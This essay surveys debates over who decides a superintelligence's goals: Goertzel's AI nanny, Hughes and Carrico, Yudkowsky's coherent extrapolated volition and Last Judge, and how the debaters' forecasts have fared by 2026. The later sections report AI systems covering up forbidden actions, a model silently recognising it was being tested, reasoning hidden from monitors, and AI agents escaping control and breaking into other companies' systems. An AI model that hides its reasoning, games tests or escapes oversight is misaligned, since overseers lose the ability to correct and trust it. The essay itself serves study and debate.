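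The deadline and the majority rule make the nanny less alarming than the steward. But the nanny would also estimate what the majority would oppose, and because it watches everyone and provides most of what they need, it could easily influence their views. The deadline is useful only if people know how to build a safe successor by then. Goertzel presented the nanny as an idea worth considering rather than a settled recommendation.

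Goertzel remained hostile to secrecy. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, he objected to what he saw as their elitism, especially the idea that a small group should perhaps develop advanced AI in secret. He also complained that they often showed only that a catastrophe was possible and then wrote as if it were likely. In 2017 he helped to found SingularityNET, a network on which developers can offer AI programs without a central owner. In 2025 he was still arguing for open and decentralised development, and he rejected Yudkowsky's view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. An open network makes it harder for one company to control AI, but it has no overseer to stop a careless member.

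### Hughes, Carrico and the missing public

Hughes (2002) argued in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that the extropians' belief in the Singularity allowed them to neglect politics. He compared the Singularity to the Second Coming, which "does not require any specific collective action". On this view, it would suddenly elevate the technically skilled and probably wipe out everyone else, so each person's best plan was to stay at the forefront of technology. Hughes cited an early 2002 poll of the extropian list in which 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. More than 80% were male, and on average they expected the next great upheaval in 2017.

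Hughes wanted transhumanists to accept government action on safety and fairness. The World Transhumanist Association had already moved in this direction. Its declaration called for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", and its FAQ suggested that a society worried about inequality could use taxes to give everybody access to enhancement. Hughes also thought that humans and posthumans would need common institutions, including an international police force to protect each from the other.

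Hughes's criticism fits people who were simply waiting for the Singularity better than it fits Yudkowsky, who thought its outcome depended on hard work. But Yudkowsky expected a small team to do that work, so Hughes's complaint about collective action still applies. Hughes said much less about how a police force could restrain a mind far more intelligent than its officers. His institutions best suit a slow change in which many people gain new abilities at different times.

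Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, criticized the movement more fundamentally. He held that people should have a say in the decisions that affect them, and he valued democracy for its own sake as well as for its results. He rejected the forecasts of superintelligence that the other plans depended on, and compared believers in the Singularity to a religious cult. In his view, talk of a coming machine god encouraged people to defer to unelected technologists and distracted them from problems such as malicious software.

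A sympathetic critic replied that many movements resemble religions in some way, and that people still have to examine the forecasts. The forecasts do need examining, since even a cult can make a correct prediction. But Carrico's political point does not depend on the forecasts being wrong. Even if superintelligence is coming, the people who first predicted it have no more right than anyone else to decide what it should do.

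### Who decides and who can correct a mistake

| Plan | Who decides | Who can correct a mistake | If someone ignores the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's regulated AI | Elected governments, under public pressure | Inspectors and legislators at first, later the machines themselves | Police and inspectors look for large computers, and treaties cover other countries |
| AI Buddha | Its builders, preferably after persuading the public | The AI, once it outgrows its teachers | Nothing stops a rival from launching first |
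| AI Big Brother | Whoever builds it first | The steward, which people have no reliable way to replace | The steward finds and stops them |
| AI nanny | Whoever builds it first | The nanny, guided by its estimate of majority opinion, until a successor takes over | The nanny's robots stop them |
| Hughes's institutions | Voters and international bodies | Voters and later governments | Ordinary and international police enforce the law |

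Hibbard's regulation would end at the Singularity, although it looks much more democratic than Goertzel's AI Buddha. Hibbard wrote that enforcement would then be the AIs' concern, and that safe ones could design their successors and check one another. Voters would have chosen the first machine's values, but they would then depend on those values as completely as if Goertzel had chosen them.

The plans that are best at stopping rule-breakers are also the hardest to correct if they go wrong. An outlaw could hide a small computer from Hibbard's inspectors but probably not from the steward, which would watch everyone all the time. That surveillance would also prevent people who decided the steward was a mistake from secretly building a replacement.

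## Whose wishes count: coherent extrapolated volition, 2004

By 2004 Yudkowsky thought that nobody, himself included, should choose a superintelligence's goals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that the machine should predict what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act on those wishes where they agree. The 2001 design had explained how an AI could correct its goals, and the new paper explained what he wanted it to aim for. A team that succeeded at the technical work would still have to give the machine a goal, but he did not consider this the hardest part of the problem, because a team that failed at the technical work would probably kill everyone whatever it had intended.

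### What people ask for and what they want

Yudkowsky's first example is a man named Fred, who may take one of two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose after improvements such as gaining this knowledge.

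The AI would try to predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and better, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act only where it could predict these wishes and where they agreed. The wishes would also determine which of people's desires the AI counted and whether it kept using this method.

Yudkowsky used an imagined murder to show why it matters what people wish they were. Fred decides to murder Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. The murder is Fred's decision but not his volition. Yudkowsky also thought growing up together mattered, because people change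 one another's minds, and someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would become a different person.

Yudkowsky used three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he expected to replace them with something better:

- Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, nobody can say simply that he will want one.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's wish is muddled if he would refuse a banana when offered one and complain if he didn't get one.
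- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend should stay close to what the friend currently wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him, because humans predict badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives. Yudkowsky would let an AI overrule everyone in a way that he would not let a friend overrule Fred, which is reasonable only if the AI is much better than people at predicting and does not share their tendency to meddle.

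Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly object. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. For example, if each person in the larger group counted for 1 and each in the smaller group for 7, the smaller group would win by 70 to 60. He gave no such weights, so somebody would still have to choose them.

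The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to promote it. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody now could understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes. If the predictions became too uncertain, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

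### Three disputes in one valley

Suppose humanity consists of a hundred people in one valley: 40 farmers, 35 fishers and 25 pilgrims. The farmers want to dam the river to water their fields, and the fishers want it to run freely. The fishers want to drain a marsh because they think its air gives them fever, and the pilgrims want to keep it for its reeds. The farmers also want to build houses on a hill that the pilgrims hold sacred.

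The AI knows that there is plenty of water under the fields and that the fever comes from a polluted spring. If the farmers knew about the water, they would rather dig wells than build a dam. If the fishers knew about the spring, they would want to clean it and leave the marsh alone. Everyone's better-informed wishes about the river and the marsh agree, so the AI can act on them. It might dig the wells itself or just tell the farmers where to dig, depending on how they would want it to help.

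The dispute about the hill remains, because neither side is wrong about any fact that would settle it. What the AI does now depends on how it extrapolates:

| Procedure | Wishes about the hill | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| It adds the missing facts and counts people | 40 for houses, 25 against, the fishers indifferent | Leaves the valley to decide |
| It adds the facts and counts each pilgrim's stronger wish three times | 40 for houses, 75 against | Blocks the houses |
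| It imagines the pilgrims studying the history of their religion, then living among the others | The pilgrims lose their faith, and nobody objects to houses | Allows the houses |
| It imagines everyone living together for fifty years, then studying history | The others come to love the hill, and nobody wants houses there | Protects the hill |

Each procedure is a plausible way to work out what these people would want if they were wiser. Leaving the decision to the people in the valley isn't neutral either, because the farmers outnumber the pilgrims and can simply start building.

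Yudkowsky could answer that if the order of learning changes the result, the wish has too much spread and the AI should not act. But he also said he would accept letting an AI that found no agreement try one other order of steps before giving up. In the valley, the last two procedures both produce complete agreement, so the AI would use whichever was listed first and never try the other. The programmers would decide what happens to the hill by choosing which to list first, perhaps without knowing it.

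### A process that can replace itself

Yudkowsky did not expect programmers to get the procedure exactly right, so he made it an "initial dynamic", a process for finding a better one. Once it could answer difficult questions about people's wishes well enough, it would work out what code humanity would want to run and replace itself with that code. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, a legislature or something nobody had thought of. If people would prefer no such machine, it would shut itself down.

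He revised this part two days after writing it. He had been treating the procedure partly as a world to live in, with a few background rules anybody could learn, as people now learn that everyone grows old. He decided to leave such rules out at the start because they were guesses and would be hard to remove later. He also worried that if every change needed a compromise, people would be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. A strong enough agreement might therefore need to be able to rewrite everything.

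Letting a majority remove bad rules also lets it remove good ones. Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of people might remain selfish even after extrapolation. They could let anyone with a computer create conscious beings on it and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by this, or they could exclude the other 20% from later decisions. He called this "a real possibility".

A reader, Christian Rovner, wanted certain rights that no majority could override. Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them on humanity would amount to taking over the world. He also rejected giving each person their own wish, because a collective process could later hand control to individuals, while a system built around individuals would have no way to choose a different arrangement. Such a system might also fail people who cannot yet want what is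 good for them. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn the baby into something very strange.

His choice keeps more options open, but the people who most need protection from a majority would depend on that majority to provide it.

### Removing the reasons to fight

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated Yudkowsky's proposal as the main example of "indirect normativity", in which the builders describe how to find a final goal for a superintelligence, instead of choosing one themselves, and leave most of the work to the machine. Bostrom argued that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. People today probably have moral blind spots, as did sixteenth-century Parisians, who enjoyed watching cats burn. A machine that locked in the Parisians' values would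 have preserved that cruelty forever.

Yudkowsky gave seven reasons for his proposal. Bostrom counted three of them as versions of the same point, that nobody can write a list of rules without disastrous gaps. Yudkowsky also wanted to leave room for moral progress and to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more votes than anyone else.

Yudkowsky also wanted to give people no motive to fight over who programmed the machine. To test whether a proposal was fair, he asked people to advise the programmers without naming themselves. If a man called Dennis thinks he should own the world, he has no useful advice to give, because he cannot expect others to follow a rule that favours whoever is giving the advice.

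Yudkowsky also imagined unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who feared that their own mistakes might ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that could correct his deepest errors even if he didn't recognise them. The best advice they can give is to look beyond his present opinions and include everybody, and by the same reasoning they should follow it themselves.

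In Bostrom's version, a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist can both accept Yudkowsky's proposal because each expects that wiser and better-informed people would come to share his views. They have agreed on how to settle their argument but not on the answer, and since they cannot both be right, whoever is wrong may regret agreeing.

These arguments work on builders who admit they might be wrong. Dennis doesn't admit this, and if he builds the machine himself, he doesn't need to persuade anybody. Bostrom noted that a selfish group could still gain by leaving others out of the "extrapolation base", the set of people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. In a world of seven billion, a country of 70 million that counted only its own citizens would multiply each citizen's influence by a hundred. The country might argue that it had earned the result by paying for the project. Bostrom answered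 that the project would expose everyone to an enormous risk, and that only a share in the benefits would adequately compensate them.

Even two unselfish teams, both trying to carry out humanity's wishes, would have a reason to fight if each believed that the other's program would fail and kill everyone. Bostrom hoped that they would find a better way than war to discover which team was right, but Yudkowsky's proposal does not provide one.

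### The last judge

Yudkowsky knew that the procedure might work as designed and still produce something terrible, so he considered appointing a "Last Judge". This tolerant and broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome and could approve or veto it, but not change it.

Yudkowsky was not sure that relying on a judge was wise. He asked what an American of 1800 would have made of the year 2000. Abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone, but most would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. Any good future will contain something that horrifies people now. A judge has to tell whether such horror means that the machine has gone wrong, and this requires the moral foresight that Yudkowsky thought no programmer had.

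Yudkowsky wanted to allow the programmers about three attempts, and said that a team that needed more was incompetent, even if it saved humanity. Choosing one of three outcomes conveys about 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3), and choosing one of sixteen conveys 4. But the number of bits depends only on how many outcomes there are, not on how much they differ, so a single bit could decide between a galaxy of devout Muslims and a galaxy of atheists.

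The judge has far less power than a ruler, because he can refuse an outcome but cannot give orders. He is still the trusted individual Lorrey had hoped to find with lie detectors in 1999, and he raises the same difficulties. Somebody has to choose him, and he could sell his verdict or give in to threats. Refusing is also dangerous if a careless rival is about to launch its own machine.

Bostrom suggested a more thorough preview. An "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, would describe the future that the main AI was going to create, with figures on well-being and the life stories of a few randomly chosen inhabitants. He saw a drawback, since the Taliban member and the humanist both accept the procedure while hoping to win, and one of them would learn from a preview that he had lost. On balance he still thought it prudent to have the preview, and preferred a simple veto that the reviewer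 could use only a few times.

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in a later article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where he suggested putting the judge in a room with explosives that would go off if the judge said no, so that the programmers would learn only that they had failed. This keeps them from adjusting the future to their taste, but also from finding the fault. Thomas Cederborg, an independent critic of the proposal, argued in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that working out what goal to aim for is just as urgent with such a check. He is right that a veto can at best reject a bad goal, not supply a good one.

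### When wishes do not agree

Yudkowsky expected more agreement than present disputes suggest. Some of these disputes rest on factual mistakes, as in the valley, and others on desires that people would rather not have. He also argued that hatreds cancel out, as he had said of selfish wishes in 2001, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up.

Where people still disagree, the AI should hold back. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that it should stop a machine from turning everyone into paperclips but leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. Bostrom similarly noted that cultures with different favourite dishes can all agree that food should not be poisonous. This is a good answer to critics who fear that the AI would blend every culture into one. But many moral disputes, such as a dispute over a sacred hill, differ from pizza toppings because one side's choice destroys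 what the other values.

More reflection might also drive people further apart. In the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a participant argued that people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes do, so agreement becomes harder the further the AI extrapolates. The proposed remedy was to first find out what people agree on, then extrapolate only that. This makes agreement easier to find, but it may preserve a prejudice that nearly everyone shares now but would have rejected later.

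Recent writers put less weight on everyone reaching the same values. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) thought the most likely route to a very good future was for some people to converge on good values and then trade with the rest. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the search for a hidden goal common to humanity, arguing that people instead have the detailed moralities of their own cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner of its own approach, but does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. It plans for many people and organisations with different aims.

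Bargaining between different values has dangers of its own. Bostrom had suggested that conflicting moral theories could negotiate like parties in a parliament, and that if they failed to agree, one chosen at random would become dictator. Cederborg pointed out what would happen if people's extrapolated wishes negotiated on these terms and a few of them wanted others to suffer. Say that 1% want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, and that a good future is worth 1. For the other 99%, a failed negotiation is then worth:

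0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, so the 99% would surrender almost the whole future to avoid it. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not clever enough to carry out the proposal.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggested counting a wish about another person only if it shows concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. The rule excludes openly malicious wishes, but it is less reliable against an inquisitor who sincerely believes that torture will save his victim's soul.

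### Animals, the dead and minds not yet made

Yudkowsky wanted to start with the people alive when the AI begins its work and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees or anyone else. Bostrom agreed that leaving animals out of the starting group does not mean ignoring them, since wiser humans might want to protect them. But he thought that if the AI acts only where people broadly agree, a minority could block protection for animals or digital minds, and the result might be "morally rotten".

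On Arbital, Yudkowsky replied that few people would gain much from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence, so a small group that cared a great deal about animals could outweigh the others. This is plausible for animals but less so for digital minds, because their owners might care just as strongly about keeping them.

He also gave three reasons for not extrapolating animals' wishes directly. First, including animals might be a mistake, and if it was right, people's own extrapolated wishes could arrange it. Second, an animal's extrapolated wishes might be horrible. Third, animals were not sponsoring the project and could not withdraw their support. He noticed that the first two reasons would equally justify programmers who extrapolated only their own wishes, so the case for excluding only animals depends mostly on the third, which excludes them partly because they cannot object.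 Yet he would include babies and uncontacted tribes because ignoring powerless people is unkind, and that reason applies to chimpanzees too.

Bostrom considered avoiding the boundary by telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, and to fall back on humanity's extrapolated wishes if moral truth does not exist. This resembles what Yudkowsky had wanted in 1998, except that the builders would supply the motive. If pleasure is the only good, however, such an AI might kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom was inclined to keep the Milky Way for people and animals and give up the other hundred billion galaxies. He admitted that anyone who preferred this did not put morality first unconditionally.

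### What the designers still choose

Yudkowsky conceded that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Different starting procedures might lead to different permanent ones. He compared the programmers' influence to a bird singing outside their window, since small accidents also change history. But the programmers know that they are leaving out chimpanzees and counting every adult equally, while nobody can foresee the effects of the bird's song.

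A commenter on the Arbital article suggested that one could instead weight people by their present influence, include everyone who has ever lived, or include everyone who might live in future. The commenter also noted that equal weights may not prevent a fight, because they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators who are best placed to start one, so fairness and peace may require different procedures. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for extrapolating the volition of only part of humanity. In 2004 Yudkowsky had said that programmers who picked out the wise and kind would be taking over the world by proxy.

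Yudkowsky's later plan nevertheless gave the project's contributors a veto, though he had once said they deserved no extra vote. If the selfish 80% did exist, he did not want the AI to carry out the future they would choose. The AI would separately extrapolate the wishes of everyone who had contributed to the project, weighted by how much they had contributed, and let them accept or reject humanity's result but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would use unlimited power with no concern for others. After a second rejection, it would shut down.

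Others would limit the AI in advance. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper, objects that Yudkowsky's proposal lets extrapolated wishes decide everything. An AI would deceive people if it concluded that their wiser selves would approve of a well-meant deception. The paper recommends fixed requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which no extrapolated wish could override. People could check these requirements today, without first working out how to extrapolate wishes. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also prefers a target that people can audit. Such requirements would have given Rovner some of the protection he wanted, but somebody has to write them, and Yudkowsky expected the writers to make mistakes.

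### Agreement that nobody has given

The AI would act on what Fred would say, even though he has not said it. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they might stop thinking for themselves. Asked what would happen if people disagreed with it, he answered that they would be arguing with their own extrapolated selves. He also insisted that it would have no moral authority and that nobody had to change their opinions to match. Fred could go on disagreeing, but this would make no difference unless the AI had already taken his disagreement into account.

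Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of receiving help from outside. Yudkowsky said that people needed emergency aid and time to grow up. He thought humanity would still be solving its own problems, though "on a highly abstract level", because the programmers and donors were human. That connection is too abstract to count as permission, because a few donors cannot accept a risk on behalf of six billion others. Yudkowsky expected people's actual votes to take over once they were wise enough to vote for what they really wanted, but the AI would decide when that was. Hibbard wanted the machine to keep interacting with people rather than calculate their final wishes beforehand. This would give people a say after the launch, but not in the decision to launch.

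Yudkowsky even discouraged people from discussing the world his proposal would create. He announced that anyone who wanted to speculate about it on SL4 had to donate to the Singularity Institute first, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity, though pointing out problems remained free. He feared that people would enjoy the argument too much to do any technical work, but people can hardly agree to a future without discussing what it might be like.

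On Arbital, Yudkowsky still described coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, but no longer for the first one, because it was too complicated for anyone to get right on the first attempt. He now thought that the first advanced AI should carry out limited tasks and remove the immediate danger, and that people could agree in advance to use the second to extrapolate humanity's wishes. This would leave time to ask the public. In the meantime, the first AI would take instructions from its builders, and nobody else could make them keep their promise to give up control.

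## How the debaters' forecasts and assumptions have fared

Nobody had built a superintelligence by December 2026, so most of what the debaters argued about has yet to happen. But they also gave dates, many of which have passed, and made assumptions about who would build the machine, how well its builders would understand it and whether anyone could slow them down.

### The dated forecasts

Yudkowsky gave most of his dates on 25 March 1999, while arguing that humanity had too little time to choose its first Power carefully. Den Otter quoted them in his reply the same day, and Burkhead repeated several of them four days later. The table also includes two forecasts from the first post of *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, in March 2000, and a target from *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI project.

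| Event | What Yudkowsky wrote | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 at the earliest, most realistically before 2015 | No such war, and nobody has built self-copying assemblers |
| Elisson, his planned AI | 2006 at the most optimistic | He never built it |
| A seed AI becomes superintelligent | Most realistically 2020 | It did not happen |
| The first human becomes a Power | 2025 at the earliest, most realistically 2040 | Nobody has, and 2040 is still to come |
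| Humanity survives | At most a 30% chance, "probably less" | He set no deadline, so nobody can score this yet |
| His project finishes a seed AI | Target of 2010, preferably 2005 | He missed it |
| A seed AI with Sysop instructions | "A realistic possibility" before 2015 | Nobody built one |
| A thousand people upload together | Not realistic before 2015 | He was right |

The forecast of war mattered most because it was Yudkowsky's main reason for haste. He chose 2010 as the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, and warned that nobody could count on having until 2020. By 2020, neither superintelligence nor those weapons had appeared.

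One missed date is only mild evidence against Yudkowsky's view of the danger. Suppose that "most realistic" meant an even chance of war before 2015, and that a sceptic would have said 5%. Peace was then 1.9 times as likely if the sceptic was right (0.95 ÷ 0.5). A forecast of extinction is also hard to check fairly, because nobody would be alive to record that it had come true. The day after Yudkowsky gave his figures, Brown wrote that humanity had a very good chance of surviving advanced technology even without an early seed AI. His forecast has fared better so far, but it is largely untested because the technology he had in mind hasn't arrived either.

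Yudkowsky did better on the order of events. The war he expected first has not happened, but AI is far ahead of uploading, as he predicted. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, warned investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That would be a step towards the self-improvement Yudkowsky had described. If it led to a superintelligence by 2030, his forecast of 2020 would have been no more than ten years too early.

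In October 2000, a participant in another thread said it was foolish to name any date, because an intelligence explosion might come by 2020, in 2520 or the next day. This was the forecast least likely to be proved wrong, but it did little to help people decide whether to hurry.

### Whether a small project could get there first

Yudkowsky planned to build the first seed AI with a small team. Den Otter, writing about uploading, thought money would matter more. He expected uploading to begin with expensive prototypes in one or several laboratories, and he suggested that getting rich was the most useful thing a transhumanist organisation could do. A subscriber replying to Burkhead agreed that reaching the Singularity took time, brains and money, and that money was what the movement had least of.

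The companies now leading in AI spend sums that nobody on the list could have raised. By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in future commitments, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that falls before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so a full year at that rate would bring in $68.0 billion, slightly less than the payments due in those twelve months.

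These figures exaggerate the cost of building an AI, because they include computers that Anthropic needs to serve its customers. Its main competitors also spend heavily. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Hibbard, who had expected the most dangerous AIs to run on $5 billion computers, was much closer than people who expected a few programmers to build one on spare hardware.

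OpenAI began as a small project, with $38 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its first years. A small team could reach the front of the field, but it had to become a very large company to stay there. Somebody might still discover a method that needs far less computing, which would give small projects a chance again. Even in a large company, a few people may decide what a superintelligence is for.

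No company has pulled far ahead. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* placed Anthropic in front of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, but described the lead as one that "could be fleeting". Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI work. Anthropic also depends on Google's cloud computing, on which it has committed to spend about $121.3 billion. This looks more like Hanson's world, in which the leader has to trade with everyone else, than like Drexler's leading force. Sandberg's view that somebody with a new technology would have close competitors also fits the evidence so far.

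### Whether the builders can read the machine

In 1999 Yudkowsky said he would trust no mind unless he could see its source code. He assumed that programmers would write the important parts of an AI themselves and so would know how its motives worked. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Engineers write the program that trains a network, but the training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. An engineer can look up any of those numbers and still not know why the system gave a particular answer.

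Interpretability researchers try to work this out. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they work together. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved most of its effort to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

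Lindsey gave several reasons for the change. AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the systems were "thinking" at the time. People can read the reasoning that models write down, but newer models do more of it without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

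One of the newer tools translates a network's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together:

1. The first copy receives a list of numbers recorded inside the model while it is working, and writes a description in ordinary language.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
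3. Both get a better score when the reconstruction is closer to the original, so the description has to carry real information about what was happening inside the model.

The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This partly supports Brown's 1998 warning that an AI would see through Hanson's tests, although recognising a test is not the same as cheating on it. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or understandable descriptions, so the researchers had to check its findings by other methods.

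Some researchers are more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that people can now understand most neurons, the small units of a network, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. Earlier researchers had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many concluded that networks pack ideas together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on poor design in the early networks and on weak tools. After improvements to one well-known image network, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to predict what a superintelligence would do with overwhelming power.

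Yudkowsky's assumption was therefore wrong about the systems people have built so far. This undermines his main reason for trusting a machine more than a person, but part of it still holds. Researchers can copy a network, record everything that happens inside it and repeat the same test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a person. These advantages currently let them catch some problems but not rule out others.

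On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the Extropians list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he now considers Friendly AI a failed project, because developers build "black boxes" whose workings they cannot inspect. Other participants answered that today's models are only tools for building the next kind of AI, which might reason more transparently. That is possible, but someone would still have to check a design produced by a machine they did not understand.

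### Whether slowing down is futile

In March 2000 den Otter wrote that stopping progress was impossible "unless you nuke everything to hell". Yudkowsky thought for years that restraint would only let worse people take the lead. He now holds almost the opposite view. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement he wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and argues that a sufficiently aggressive response by governments could prevent it.

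In the January debate, Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. Mindplex's reviewer, who supports rapid AI development, reports that Yudkowsky would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it meant a conventional war. He had condemned a similar rule when Leitl proposed it in September 2000. A treaty between governments differs from one man's private judgement, since others can inspect its terms and argue about them. But people in a country that had refused to sign might reasonably see little difference, since they would be bombed under rules they had never accepted.

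More argued that not building advanced AI is dangerous too, because everyone is dying of old age and AI could help to save them. Yudkowsky used to hold this position, and in 2000 he stressed that people would die during any delay. That is still true, but he no longer thinks that a hurried project has a good chance of saving anybody.

Yudkowsky demanded near-perfect safety, but other participants preferred several imperfect layers of protection. They suggested an "immune system" of technologies, including vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against dangerous AI. Bradbury had offered a similar idea in 2001, and Brian Atkins's doubt about outwitting a more intelligent attacker still applies. Vita-More observed that the four of them were good people who had known one another for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." The reviewer took this as a sign that disagreement is healthy,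 and it often is among people of roughly equal power, because none of them can impose an answer on the others.

The case for a ban has strengthened in two ways since Leitl proposed one. The nanotechnological war that made waiting look dangerous has not happened. The strongest AI systems also use enormous computing facilities, as Leitl expected, whereas Smigrodzki had feared that inspectors would have to search every desktop. This second advantage could disappear if a more efficient method made such facilities unnecessary.

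However, the same spending gives companies strong reasons not to stop. Some of Anthropic's agreements may require it to pay for computing it does not use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must order capacity years in advance and could lose customers to competitors if it orders too little. In September 2026, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were calling for slower development, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. That month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act before another warning. In November, according to EconoTimes, Californian nonprofits asked a court to stop five groups of developers from building more capable systems.

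*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien, September 2026) lists the year's incidents, including AI agents that escaped OpenAI's control and broke into other companies' systems. These incidents show that developers can lose control of AI weaker than a superintelligence, but not that a ban would hold. Nobody has enforced a worldwide ban, so nobody knows whether slowing down is futile.

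### The trusted founder again

OpenAI exists partly because its founders assumed that nobody could stop the development of AI. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk in an email that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn largely from the court case between the two men. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

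Two years later the founders were arguing about which of them should be in charge. Musk wanted to be chief executive as well as a major shareholder. In September 2017 Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", in an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was their term for the better-than-human AI they hoped to build.

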